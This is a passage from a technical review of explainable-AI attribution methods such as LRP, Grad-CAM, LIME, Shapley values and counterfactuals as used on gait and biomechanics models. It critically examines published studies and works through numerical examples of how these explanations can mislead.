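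In the doctoral thesis *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and its Applications in Running Biomechanics*, Hoitz (2022) trained separate networks for individual runners and grouped the runners by their relevance patterns to find people who adapt to a change of shoes in similar ways. Hoitz treated the differences between individual relevance maps, which averaging would have removed, as the result.

Muscle activity is distinctive too. *Individuals have unique muscle activation signatures as revealed during gait and pedaling* describes recordings from eight leg muscles of 80 people, 53 of whom came back on another day. Aeles and others then applied LRP to a linear SVM that recognised 78 people from such recordings. The relevance patterns were highly consistent between conditions and days and depended little on the choice of training data. Because the model was linear, LRP amounted to multiplying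 each weight by its input, so this consistency reflects people's muscles and the SVM's training more than LRP itself.

### Landing before and after fatigue

In *A new method applied for explaining the landing patterns*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for a change that people share rather than for individual habits. They recorded 56 healthy men landing on one leg, five times before and five times after a fatiguing exercise. The models' inputs were the angles and moments of the hip, knee and ankle in three directions, and the researchers split the data by subject. A fully connected network labelled 99.5% of the landings correctly, an SVM 98.0% and a convolutional network 93.9%.

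LRP assigned 41.0% of the relevance to the knee, 30.6% to the ankle and 28.4% to the hip. Bending and straightening received 37.8%, and the other two directions of movement received 32.6% and 29.7%. An even division among the three joints or the three directions would give 33.3% each, so only the knee stands out clearly. Relevance was mildly concentrated in the first 22% of the landing, which received 27.1%, although the researchers emphasise the importance of this early phase. Knee flexion ranked highest of the 18 curves, with 8.3% compared with 5.6% under an even division.

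The reported accuracy of a baseline that always picks the most common class, 74.1%, raises doubts about the analysis, because with 280 landings in each class it should be about 50%. The reported figure also ranges from 53.9% to 74.1% depending on which curves the models received, although such a baseline ignores the curves. In addition, the fatigued landings always came second, so practice or slipping markers could have helped the models tell them from the non-fatigued ones.

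### Multiple sclerosis from a phone

Relevance is harder to interpret when the input is a raw sensor signal. In *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis*, Creagh, Lipsmeier and colleagues (2021) used smartphone recordings of two-minute walks by 24 healthy people, 52 with mild multiple sclerosis and 21 with moderate disability from the disease. They trained a convolutional network to recognise everyday activities in large public data sets, then adapted it to diagnose multiple sclerosis.

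The adapted network distinguished healthy people from those with moderate disability with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a network trained only on the walks and 80.0% for an SVM with hand-chosen features. When distinguishing healthy people from those with mild disease, the three models reached 77.6%, 65.8% and 67.1%, respectively. Labelling everyone in this second comparison as having mild disease would give 68.4%, so an explanation of either weaker model would describe a model that had learned almost nothing useful.

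LRP scored every sample of the phone's acceleration in windows of 2.56 seconds, which is about five steps. The researchers interpreted these scores by comparing them by eye with a plot of the signal's frequencies over time. From individual examples, they concluded that step rate, walking speed and disturbances in the rhythm distinguished the patients. The first two are plausible, because people with moderate disability took 7.9 seconds to walk 25 feet and healthy people took 5.0. But a comparison by eye only suggests a hypothesis about step rate, which researchers could test by changing the step rate in the signal and observing the model's output.

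### Grad-CAM in clinical studies

Cerebral palsy produces several recognisable walking patterns, and classifying them helps clinicians choose a treatment. Slijepčević, Kranzl and colleagues (2022) built gaitXplorer, an interactive program that highlights the parts of a patient's curves that Grad-CAM marks as important. Two gait experts used it to inspect the explanations for eight patients. A study this small can show whether clinicians find the display usable, but not whether the highlighted regions are right.

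*Explainable Machine Learning in Human Gait Analysis* (Slijepcevic, Zeppelzauer and colleagues, 2023) compares neural networks with random forests and decision trees on data from children with cerebral palsy. According to *A systematic review on machine learning approaches in cerebral palsy research*, the tree-based models did better and relied more on clinically relevant regions. The best accuracy was 93.4%, from a random forest that used only the bending and straightening of the knee and ankle. *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection* (2024) tests how reliable Grad-CAM's maps are for a network that predicts cerebral palsy from videos of babies' movements.

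Grad-CAM came from image recognition, and several groups turn movement into images before applying it. The type of image determines what a highlighted area can mean. *Explainable Deep-Learning-Based Gait Analysis of Hip–Knee Cyclogram*, which concerns the progression of scoliosis, gives the network a loop that plots the hip angle against the knee angle. A highlighted area refers to a combination of the two joint angles, which a map over separate curves cannot show. *Sway frequencies may predict postural instability in Parkinson's disease* converts the swaying of standing people into pictures of frequency over time, so a highlighted area refers to a rate of swaying at a certain moment. The researchers could not tell the patients' pictures from those of healthy people by eye, so they had no easy way to judge the maps.

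A map can be useful for casting doubt on a good result. In *Utilization of Micro-Doppler Radar to Classify Gait Patterns*, a convolutional network distinguished young walkers from elderly ones with 97.8% accuracy, better than the LSTM network the researchers had proposed. After looking at the Grad-CAM maps, they judged that this accuracy was not necessarily reliable.

### Walking speed in 2026

*Explainable AI for gait speed analysis from multimodal data fusion* describes networks trained to sort the walks of 50 healthy adults into four speed classes. The best model, a convolutional network with several parallel streams, used the positions of 52 markers. On ten people left out of training, it reached an F1 score (a measure lowered by both missed and false labels) of 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for an SVM. With forces as input, splitting the data by trial instead of by person inflated the SVM's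 score from 30.1% to 66.3%.

They then compared several LRP rules by removing the inputs each ranked highest, and chose a preset that combines different rules. The most relevant markers were on the right shoulder and shoulder blade for very slow walking, the left shoulder and shoulder blade for slow walking, the left heel and forefoot for moderate speed, and both ankles for fast walking. The researchers conclude that the model relies on the upper body at slow speeds and the lower legs at fast ones.

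Differences in how people walk at 0.3 and 0.6 metres per second do not easily explain the switch from the right shoulder to the left. Both shoulders move forward with the body, so their markers provide overlapping information and the network could have used either. This probably undermines the finding about sides, though the finding about the upper body may still hold.

Slow strides take longer, and the researchers padded the shorter trials with zeros to match the longest, so a network could estimate speed from where the signal ends. A gradient-times-input map would not show the network using this padding, because the method gives no attribution to an input that is exactly zero. Training a simple model on trial length alone would show how well length predicts speed.

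### When the output is a quantity

All these networks classify recordings, as do those in the studies of LRP on force data listed in *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*. The formulas work just as well for a network that estimates a quantity, such as the knee moment from inertial sensor data. The attributions then have the same unit as the output, which makes them easier to understand but makes the choice of reference more important.

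If the network estimates a peak moment of 60 Nm, basic LRP divides all 60 Nm among the inputs, apart from any share that goes to biases. A clinician is more likely to ask why the moment is 60 Nm when healthy walkers have 45 Nm. Integrated gradients can address that question if the reference is a typical healthy recording for which the network outputs 45 Nm, because the scores then add up to the 15 Nm difference.

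A network that estimates the whole moment curve has 101 outputs, and each has its own map. With six sensor channels of 101 points, one step produces 606 × 101 = 61,206 scores. Researchers can reduce this number by explaining only the peak, but they then have to choose between each person's own peak and a fixed percentage of stance. At a fixed percentage, one person's moment may be at its highest while another's is still rising.

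## Explaining a prediction by changing or removing inputs

Researchers can also explain a model without looking inside it, by changing the input and recording how the output responds. This works for any model they can run, including a random forest, and the amount of computation depends mainly on the number of predictions. The amounts given below are for an input of 606 values, which make up a pair of force recordings.

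### Shuffling an input between people

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs after someone scrambles one of its inputs. The researcher measures the average error on the test data, shuffles the values of input *j* among the trials, and measures the error again:

ν*ⱼ* = (1/*N*) Σₙ *L*(*y*ₙ, *f*(**x**ₙ′)) − (1/*N*) Σₙ *L*(*y*ₙ, *f*(**x**ₙ)).

Here *L* is the error on one trial, *y*ₙ is the correct answer, **x**ₙ is the recording, and **x**ₙ′ is the same recording with another trial's value in position *j*. With 500 test trials and ten shuffles per input, 606 inputs require about 3 million predictions, which a small model can make in minutes. The result is one ranking of the inputs for the whole data set, so it does not explain any single patient's label.

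Shuffling single points of a curve usually shows little. Suppose a model averages the 11 force values from 15% to 25% of stance. Shuffling one of them changes the average by only an eleventh of the difference between two people's values at that point, so all 11 points look unimportant. Shuffling the 11 values as a block gives each trial an intact piece of someone else's curve, and the score then shows how much the model relies on that part of the step.

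Shuffling can also produce combinations of values that never occur. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the example of children who are retired. A model has not been trained on such cases, so its output for them can be arbitrary. In one test, they trained a linear regression with interaction terms on house prices. Shuffling one input, a zoning measure, raised the squared error by about 220, while always guessing the average price would give a squared error of about 84. When they allowed only realistic replacement values, the increase was 0.72. A random forest was much less affected, probably because its predictions are averages of training values and so cannot fall outside their range.

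Their restricted method predicts input *j* from the other inputs and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, so it measures the information that only input *j* contains. They tried it on a test case from *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), in which ten inputs add up to the output. When two of the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the correct restricted importance of each was 0.033, compared with 0.167 when they were independent. On a force curve, where each value is almost fully predictable from its neighbours, every point would score close to zero. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) notes that restricting the shuffle changes what the score means, so the restricted score isn't just a more accurate version of the unrestricted one. Foote and Krizanc's *TRIP* (2025) instead offers a statistical test that flags scores made unreliable by unrealistic combinations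 of inputs.

### Masking part of one recording

Masking explains a single prediction. The researcher replaces a set *S* of input values with a reference input **r** and records the change in output:

Δ(*S*) = *f*(**x**) − *f*(**x** with the values in *S* taken from **r**).

Masking each of the 606 values in turn takes 607 predictions, including one for the unchanged recording. For a linear model, the result is each value's exact contribution, *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ). For other models, masking one part at a time can miss evidence that appears twice, as in the earlier example of a patient who lands softly and pushes off weakly.

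Researchers can also keep one part and mask everything else. Removing a part tests whether it is necessary for the prediction, and keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient. In the example, neither the soft landing nor the weak push-off is necessary for the label "patient", but each is sufficient.

Gabet, Kohn and colleagues (2026) used both tests in *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion*. They recorded 3,414 adults with a depth camera during five tasks, such as treadmill walking and standing up from a chair. A foundation model is a network trained on a large general data set and then reused for many tasks. This one learned by reconstructing skeleton recordings with about 70% of the data hidden. It turned each recording into 1,024 numbers, which simpler models used to predict age, body composition, blood values and other health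 measures. The correlation between predicted and actual age was about 0.69.

To see which parts of the body mattered, the researchers divided 26 joints into head, torso, arms and legs and used only the treadmill recordings. In the first condition, they set the joints of one group to zero and measured the loss of performance, which was typically between −0.05 and 0.17. A negative loss means the prediction improved without that group. In the second, they set all joints outside the group to zero and measured the remaining performance, which was typically between 0.1 and 0.7. They rescaled each set of four results to run from 0 to 1, added the two values for each group and rescaled the sum.

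The legs ranked first in 9 of 12 body systems, and the torso ranked first for sleep and lifestyle measures. For age, the legs mattered most in men, and the arms and torso in women.

Gabet and colleagues write that a region counts as important only if it is both necessary and sufficient, but a high sum of the two values doesn't guarantee both. A region with 1.0 on one test and 0.2 on the other outranks a region with 0.55 on both. Rescaling also hides how large the differences were. Losses of 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 would become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, as would losses a hundred times larger. The unscaled results of both tests would be more informative than the combined score.

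### Movements that no body could make

Gabet and colleagues centred each skeleton on or near the pelvis, so setting a joint to zero moves it to that point rather than removing it from the skeleton. With the legs masked, the input describes a person whose hips, knees, ankles and feet are all at that point.

Their network was partly prepared for this because zeros also replaced hidden joints during training, but each gap lasted only 16 frames, or about half a second. Training only on complete skeletons doesn't teach a network to treat zeros as missing data.

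In *Topology-aware validation of 3D skeleton kinematics for athletic movement classification using AthletePose3D*, Yang, Luo and Xiao (2026) show that a classifier trained on complete skeletons can fail almost entirely when joints are masked. They trained the classifier to recognise 18 kinds of athletic movement, then damaged the test recordings in various ways. Its macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the classes, was 0.873 on clean recordings, 0.871 with mild noise, 0.801 with a quarter of the frames missing and 0.003 with joints randomly masked.

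Guessing at random among 18 equally common movements would give a score of about 0.05. A classifier would score 0.003 if it assigned every recording to a single class that made up about 3% of the test set. The masked skeletons therefore probably pushed the classifier towards particular wrong answers as well as withholding information, so the 0.870 drop in score does not measure how much information the masked joints normally provide.

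Masking a window of a force curve can violate the laws of mechanics. If the vertical force is set to zero from 30% to 50% of stance, when the other foot is in the air, nothing supports the body. The recording then describes a person who is in free fall for about 0.12 seconds and then carries on walking. Using the group mean instead of zero is less drastic but still causes problems. If the mean is 0.1 body weights above the patient's own force in that window, the extra force would add about 0.12 metres per second to the body's upward speed. In steady walking, a lower force elsewhere in the stride would have to compensate, but masking leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. The curve also jumps at both ends of the window, although the low-pass filter removed such fast changes from the training data.

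Joint angles are linked in a similar way. Replacing the swing-phase knee curve with a straight knee, while leaving the hip and ankle unchanged, would make the foot pass through the floor.

The model's response to an impossible movement shows what it would output if a sensor failed and delivered zeros, which a clinic may need to know. It doesn't show what the model would output if the patient moved differently, because a real change in one joint would alter the others. It is also weak evidence of what the model relies on in ordinary recordings, since two networks that give the same outputs for every real step may give different outputs for free fall.

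Researchers can reduce the problem by taking the replacement from a real person with a similar step and blending it in at the edges. They can also train the model on masked recordings as well, as Gabet and colleagues did, or repeat the analysis with several references. If the top-ranked region changes with the reference, the ranking reflects the choice of reference more than the patient.

### LIME

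LIME masks many parts at once in random combinations and fits a linear model to the results. In its version for curves, the steps are:

1. Divide the recording into *d* parts.
2. Make *K* copies, each with a random selection of parts replaced by the reference.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give copies that resemble the original more weight.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present.

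If *z*ₖᵢ is 1 when copy *k* contains part *i* and 0 when it doesn't, the fit minimises

Σₖ πₖ [*f*(**x**ₖ) − *b* − Σᵢ φᵢ*z*ₖᵢ]²,

where πₖ is the weight of copy *k*. Users often add a penalty that keeps the number of parts in the explanation small. The coefficients φᵢ are the attributions.

With 606 separate values, the linear model has 607 unknowns, including the constant *b*, so fitting it takes at least 607 copies, and getting stable scores usually takes several thousand. Since the copies are random, two runs can produce different explanations of the same prediction. The result also depends on how quickly the weights πₖ fall with distance. If they fall quickly, the explanation describes how the original model behaves close to the recording, and if they fall slowly, it averages over curves that differ greatly from the recording.

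Dindorf, Teufl and colleagues applied LIME to 2,100 joint-angle values from patients with hip replacements, where there are more than three times as many unknowns.

### Shapley values

Shapley values replace LIME's adjustable weights with a fixed rule from game theory. As in the ankle-moment example, an input's score is its average contribution over all orders:

φᵢ = (1/*M*!) Σ_R [*v*(*S*_R ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*_R)].

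*M* is the number of inputs, *R* is one order in which they can be added, and *S*_R is the set of inputs added before input *i* in that order. The function *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output when no inputs are known.

Exact calculation requires *v* for every subset of inputs. With 606 inputs there are 2⁶⁰⁶ subsets, a number with 183 digits, so programs estimate the result from a random sample of input orders. Sampling 200 orders takes about 121,000 evaluations of *v*. If each evaluation averages over 100 reference recordings, one explanation takes about 12 million predictions.

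KernelSHAP, a widely used member of the SHAP family, fits a weighted linear model to masked copies of the input, as LIME does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that a certain choice of weights makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values, apart from sampling error. The same survey cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

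Part of the disagreement comes from how *v* handles missing inputs, since a model can't run without them. Chen and colleagues call the results interventional Shapley values when the program fills the gaps with values from the whole data set, and observational Shapley values when it draws values that fit the known inputs. Other papers call these marginal and conditional Shapley values, respectively.

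### One model, two sets of Shapley values

Suppose a model takes two inputs, such as peak force (*x*₁) and loading rate (*x*₂, how steeply the force rises), but uses only the first, so *f* = *x*₁. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8. For a patient with *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the output is 1.

| Known inputs | *v*, filling in independently | *v*, respecting the correlation |
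|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The versions differ only in the third row. Filling in *x*₁ independently gives an average of 0. Accounting for the correlation gives 0.8, because people whose loading rate is 1 have an average peak force of 0.8.

Two inputs can be added in two orders. If missing inputs are filled in independently, *x*₁ adds 1 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). If they are filled in using the correlation, *x*₁ adds 1 when it comes first and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 when it comes second, which averages to 0.6. Input *x*₂ adds 0.8 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, which averages to 0.4, so the Shapley values are (0.6, 0.4).

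The pair (1, 0) shows which stored numbers the model uses, so if a software fault corrupts the loading rate, the output stays the same. The pair (0.6, 0.4) shows how much each measurement reveals about the model's output. A clinic that could measure only the loading rate could still predict the output fairly well. Neither pair shows what would happen if the patient trained to load the leg more slowly, because that depends on whether the peak force would change too.

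*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example with two yes-or-no inputs and calls the credit for the unused input misleading. Chen and colleagues see a use for such credit, which could reveal that a model relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers removed. They trained a linear model without body mass index (BMI) to predict death within five years in 25,535 people. The observational values still gave BMI credit because it is correlated with inputs such as waist circumference. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the independent version for finding faults in a model because it can separate BMI from weight.

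Both versions have practical problems. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that independent filling runs the model on points far outside its training data. In the example, about one in six values drawn for *x*₁ lies below −1, but among real people with a loading rate of 1, only about one in 740 has a peak force that low. This is harmless in a linear model but can cause harm in others. When Borgonovo and colleagues applied SHAP to their house-price regression, it gave one input a value of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0. Some intermediate predictions for that house were around −1,000.

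Accounting for the correlations between inputs avoids such points, but it requires estimating how all the inputs vary together. Even assuming a normal distribution, 606 force values have 183,921 variances and covariances to estimate, and the GaitRec subset has only 194 people. A report of SHAP values should therefore state which version of the method it used and which reference data.

### Why curves are grouped first

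Researchers can avoid much of this computation by treating several values as one input. The table compares the number of predictions needed for 606 separate values with the number needed for 12 groups, made by dividing each of the six force curves into an early and a late half. Both counts are for one recording and one reference input.

| Method | 606 separate values | 12 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one part at a time | 607 | 13 |
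| LIME | Several thousand | A few hundred |
| Shapley values, 200 random orders | About 121,000 | About 2,200 |
| Shapley values, exact | More than 10¹⁸² | 4,096 |

Grouping inputs also suits the data better. Masking a whole window creates a jump at each end, whereas masking scattered points creates a spike at each point. A clinician can also interpret a score for "knee, late swing" but not one for "input 437". Researchers can group skeleton data by joint and time window, as Papillon and colleagues did, and wearable-sensor data by sensor.

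But each group gets only one score, so evidence for and against a diagnosis can cancel out within it. The analyst also chooses the borders between groups. If a window ends at 20% of stance, it may cut through the first force peak in one person and include all of it in another.

The summed scores of single points can differ from the score of the group they form. For example, suppose a model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the reference value for each is 0. By symmetry, each input has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the first two sum to 2/3. If the first two are instead treated as one input when the values are computed, that group and the third input each receive 1/2. A study that groups its inputs should therefore report whether it did so before or after computing the scores.

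### SHAP and LIME for single-leg squats

*A scoping review of explainable artificial intelligence in sports science* (Kranzinger, Halmich and colleagues, 2025) found 19 studies published between 2014 and June 2024. SHAP was by far the most common method, and few studies had experts check the explanations.

Kim and Park (2026), in *Smartphone-Based Interpretable Machine Learning for Classifying Single-Leg Squat Performance*, used SHAP and LIME. They filmed 105 active adults aged 19 to 30 from the front with a phone. Two physiotherapists graded 28 people as good, 41 as moderate and 36 as poor. Before discussion, their agreement was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

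Software measured the sideways lean of the trunk, the tilt of the pelvis and the inward collapse of the knee in each video. The researchers calculated ratios, products, squares and a sum from these three angles, and kept eight features. They compared seven models on 32 people left out of training and chose AdaBoost, a tree-boosting method, which classified 27 correctly. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for this 84% accuracy is wide, at about 67% to 95%. The 84% is probably also somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best model by its results on those same people.

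SHAP ranked the sum of the three angles highest, followed by the product of the trunk and knee angles, the ratio of knee to trunk angle, and the knee angle itself. Kim and Park conclude that poor squats are associated with how the segments move together rather than with isolated joint deviations.

The ranking can't support that conclusion, because all eight features contain the knee angle. SHAP divided the credit for the knee among eight formulas, and the feature selection had already removed the trunk and pelvis angles as separate inputs. The average knee angle also rose from −2.6° in the good group to 3.7° and 13.2° in the others. Comparing the model with one that receives only the three angles would show whether the combinations add anything.

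The features also make impossible inputs hard to avoid. If an explanation method changes the knee angle and its square separately, it can give the model a knee angle of 5° with a square of 400, although the square of 5 is 25. LIME's standard version for tables changes each feature separately, and Kim and Park used 5,000 such samples for each explanation.

The explanation also closely matches the grading instructions. The physiotherapists had to judge trunk tilt, pelvic tilt and knee collapse, so a model that reproduces their grades will rely on those angles. The match shows that the software measures roughly what the raters looked at, but it is not new evidence about what makes a squat harmful.

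### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a recording that would alter the model's prediction. Given a model *f*, a recording **x** and a desired label *c*, the method searches for the altered recording **x̃** that minimises the distance *d*(**x**, **x̃**) while satisfying *f*(**x̃**) = *c*.

The explanation depends heavily on how the "smallest" change is defined. For a linear model, the shortest way to bring the score *f*(**x**) to zero, in straight-line distance, is to subtract *f*(**x**)**w**/‖**w**‖², where ‖**w**‖² is the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 3 and 4 and a score of 5, the inputs change by −0.6 and −0.8, a distance of 1. If changing fewer inputs counts as a smaller change, the best answer is to lower only the second input, by 1.25. On a force curve, the first definition would usually lead to small changes in all 606 values,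 and the second to a spike at a single point. Neither definition prevents the method from changing a suppressor variable.

For a neural network, a program usually finds the change by taking many small steps along the gradient. Each step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. Without gradients, the program can estimate the direction by slightly changing each input in turn, which takes 607 predictions per step for 606 values. A search of 5,000 steps would need about 3 million predictions.

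In *Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data*, Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues (2026) applied counterfactuals to squats, seated knee extensions and walking. The data came from 31 patients with knee problems, and each exercise had one correct form and two errors defined by physiotherapists. Eight sensors on the legs provided 48 signals, which the researchers divided into 16 groups by separating each sensor's acceleration signals from its rotation signals.

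Their method starts from an incorrect repetition and finds the most similar recording that the model labels as correct. It then blends the two:

**x̃** = (1 − *m*)**x** + *m***x**_guide.

The mask *m* has a value between 0 and 1 for each signal at each moment. Each group also has a gate that can switch the whole group off. The program uses SHAP scores to choose which groups to start with, then adjusts the masks and gates to reach the correct label with few, smooth changes.

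The researchers tested the method on 150 incorrect repetitions from people whose data was not used to train the model, and compared it with M-CELS, which treats every signal separately.

| Method | Reached the correct label | Groups changed | Signals changed | Distance from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CELS | 90.0% | 11.2 | 23.2 | 45.8 |
| Gates, starting from SHAP | 94.7% | 8.2 | 18.0 | 50.8 |
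| Gates, fixed cut-off | 88.7% | 5.2 | 11.5 | 43.5 |

The version starting from SHAP succeeded in about seven more cases out of 150 than M-CELS and changed fewer groups. But its total change was larger, although Chukwu and colleagues say proximity also improved. The fixed cut-off gave the smallest and simplest changes but failed more often. All results come from one random seed, so small differences may not appear with other seeds.

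Grouping keeps each sensor's signals together, but it doesn't ensure that a leg could make the resulting thigh and shin motions at the same time. The blend can take the thigh's motion from one recording and leave the shin's motion unchanged. The researchers judged plausibility by how smooth the changes were over time, but two smooth motions can still be incompatible.

Chukwu and colleagues' advice also goes beyond the data. For knee extension, they recommend less simultaneous activity of the hamstrings, the muscles at the back of the thigh. But they gave the model only acceleration and rotation data, not the available EMG recordings of muscle activity. A change at the hamstring sensor therefore means only that the back of the thigh moves differently, which may have causes other than hamstring activity.

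### From a raised risk to a treatment

Using these methods to choose what to correct in a patient requires strong assumptions. Changing an input that raised the patient's predicted risk would not necessarily lower the risk, as a study of injuries in college athletes illustrates.

In *Biomechanical and movement-quality predictors of lower-limb load-related injury in collegiate athletes*, Xu, Zhang and Liao (2026) tested athletes before the season and followed them for about 30 weeks. Of the 161 who completed the study, 37 had an injury linked to repeated loading, such as a tendon problem or a stress injury of the shin. The measurements came before the injuries, so pain from those injuries could not have altered them, as it could have in the study of runners with painful knees. The inputs included scores for seven movement tasks, signals from sensors on the lower back and both shins, and whether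 the athlete had been injured in the previous 12 months.

The best model, a boosted tree ensemble, had an AUROC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.79). At the chosen cut-off, it detected 57% of the injured athletes and correctly cleared 76% of the others. That means about 51 warnings, of which 21 (41%) were correct. The paper reports 46%, which doesn't fit its other figures.

The highest mean absolute SHAP values were 0.31 for previous injury (which training cannot change), 0.24 for a difference in impact between the shins, and 0.19 for the loading rate on the non-dominant leg.

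Athletes can change how they land, but an uneven landing may be a result of previous injury. Of the 40 athletes with a previous injury, 17 were injured again (43%), compared with 20 of the other 121 (17%). If only previous injury affected the risk, and it also left many athletes with an uneven landing (say 32 of the 40, compared with 24 of the other 121), injuries would occur in about 31% of the athletes who land unevenly and 19% of the rest. A model without the injury history would correctly use uneven landing to predict injuries, and SHAP would correctly show this, but teaching these athletes to land evenly would not prevent any injuries.

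Xu and colleagues included previous injury in the model, which removes part of this problem. But a yes-or-no answer about the past 12 months does not record how severe an injury was or whether there were earlier ones. They also did not measure how much the athletes trained during the season, so training load could explain some of the associations.

It is also unclear how much the movement measures add to injury history. According to the abstract, they raised the AUROC by 0.07 beyond injury history. In the results, however, that gain came from adding injury history to the movement measures, which raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.70. Based on the published counts, predicting an injury for everyone with a previous one gives an AUROC of about 0.64. The movement measures may therefore add around 0.06, but this is a rough estimate and, with 37 injuries, very uncertain.

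The researchers describe their SHAP values as "statistical associations rather than causal pathways" and warn against using them as risk scores for individuals. They do not recommend the model as a stand-alone screening tool, and they leave it to intervention research to determine whether it can reduce injuries. Yang and colleagues also say that their importance scores should not be interpreted as evidence of causation or injury risk.

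Xu and colleagues suggest closer monitoring of athletes who have both an uneven impact and a poor score on a lunge test. Monitoring requires only that the two signs predict injury, whether or not they cause it, but the evidence that they predict it comes from one season at one institution. The researchers also mention targeted movement training, which would work only if uneven impact contributes to injury and training can change the impact without shifting the load to another part of the body.

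A counterfactual makes the same step look easier because it already has the form of advice. The step is partly justified in the rehabilitation data, where the label "correct squat" describes the movement itself. A patient who really moved like the altered recording would probably squat more correctly, but this doesn't show that the patient can move that way or that the knee would benefit. Chukwu and colleagues call their explanations actionable but acknowledge that they tested them only by calculation, on one data set with few patients. They propose studies with physiotherapists and patients, and long-term studies of rehabilitation outcomes.

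For the athletes, the direct test would be a randomised trial in which only some of those with uneven impacts receive training to even them out. To detect a fall in injuries from 23% to 15% with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the trial would need about 370 athletes in each group, which in total is more than four times the size of the cohort.

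## Testing whether an explanation describes the model

An attribution map is a claim about a trained model, so researchers can check it by experimenting on that model. Gait researchers seldom run such experiments. *Explainable artificial intelligence for gait analysis*, a systematic review by Xiang and colleagues, covered four databases up to October 2024 and found 31 studies that explained a model of human gait. Only one measured how faithfully its explanations represented the model.

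| Method | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 11 |
| LRP | 7 |
| LIME | 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 |
| Attention weights | 4 |
| Permutation importance, sensitivity analysis, sparse discriminant analysis | 1 each |

The total exceeds 31 because two studies used several methods.

The reviewers also graded each study on 12 items worth two points each, and every study scored between 83.3% and 91.7%. Only one item covered the validation of explanations, so a study could get no points for it, full marks on the rest, and still reach 91.7%, the highest grade in the review. Some studies compared their maps with clinical ratings, such as the severity of freezing in Parkinson's disease, but this tests whether the maps are plausible, not whether they are faithful to the model.

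The review's counts are more reliable than its descriptions of single studies, so its findings are best checked in the original papers before being cited. Its text says that three LRP studies found asymmetrical loading in people with Parkinson's disease, but two of them, the person-recognition study with 57 participants and one that classified walkers by gender, recorded only healthy people. The text also attributes a link between ankle angle and force peaks to a study that, according to the review's own table, used only forces. It names vertical force as a key feature in another study, which used video. The table lists a convolutional network for the study of muscle signatures by Aeles and others, who explained a linear SVM.

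### What the one study measured

The exception is Mulwa, Mwangi and Mindila's *GMM‐LIME explainable machine learning model for interpreting sensor‐based human gait* (2024). It used a random forest and a multilayer perceptron on force and inertial-sensor data from 2,313 people, 2,084 of whom had musculoskeletal impairments. The force data probably came from GaitRec, which also has 2,084 patients. The method combines LIME with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of several bell-shaped clusters.

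With LIME, fidelity usually means how closely the simple model *g* reproduces the complex model *f* on the altered copies of a recording. A common measure is

*R*² = 1 − Σₖ πₖ[*f*(**x**ₖ) − *g*(**z**ₖ)]² / Σₖ πₖ[*f*(**x**ₖ) − *f̄*]²,

where πₖ is the weight of copy *k*, **z**ₖ records which parts it contains and *f̄* is the weighted average output. An *R*² of 1 means that the simple model matches the complex one on every copy.

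Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient lands softly, pushes off weakly or does both, and 0 otherwise. Keeping or removing each sign gives four copies of a patient who has both: one with both signs, two with one sign each, and one with neither. If all four have equal weight, the best simple model is 0.25 + 0.5 for a soft landing + 0.5 for a weak push-off, and its *R*² is 0.67. A third of the variation is left unexplained because no sum of separate scores can express the "or" relation.

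A high *R*² shows only that the simple model fits well on the altered copies, some of which may be movements that no body could make. *R*² also applies only to methods that fit a simple model. The tests below work for other methods too. Deletion comes first because it needs only the trained model and its maps.

| Test | What to do | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace the highest-scored inputs, then random ones | Fall in the model's output | The output falls no faster than with random deletion |
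| Deletion with retraining | Remove the same inputs from every recording and train again | Loss of accuracy on new people | Removing random inputs does as much harm |
| Randomisation | Randomise the weights, or train on shuffled diagnoses | Correlation between old and new maps | The maps stay alike |
| Repetition | Repeat across trials, random seeds, data splits and architectures | Correlation between maps | The maps change although accuracy doesn't |
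| Comparison of methods | Apply several methods to one model | Rank correlation or overlap | Agreement is no better than chance |
| Planted signal | Train a model on curves with a known change | How well the map separates changed from unchanged points | The map misses a signal that the model uses |

### Deleting the highest-scored inputs

Suppose a linear model gives a patient a score of 4.0 and a typical healthy recording a score of 0. A researcher divides the patient's force curve into five windows, which contribute 2.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the score. The researcher then replaces the windows one after another with the healthy values, starting with the window that the map ranks highest.

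| Windows replaced | Correct map | Poor map | Random order (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average height of the curve | 1.10 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

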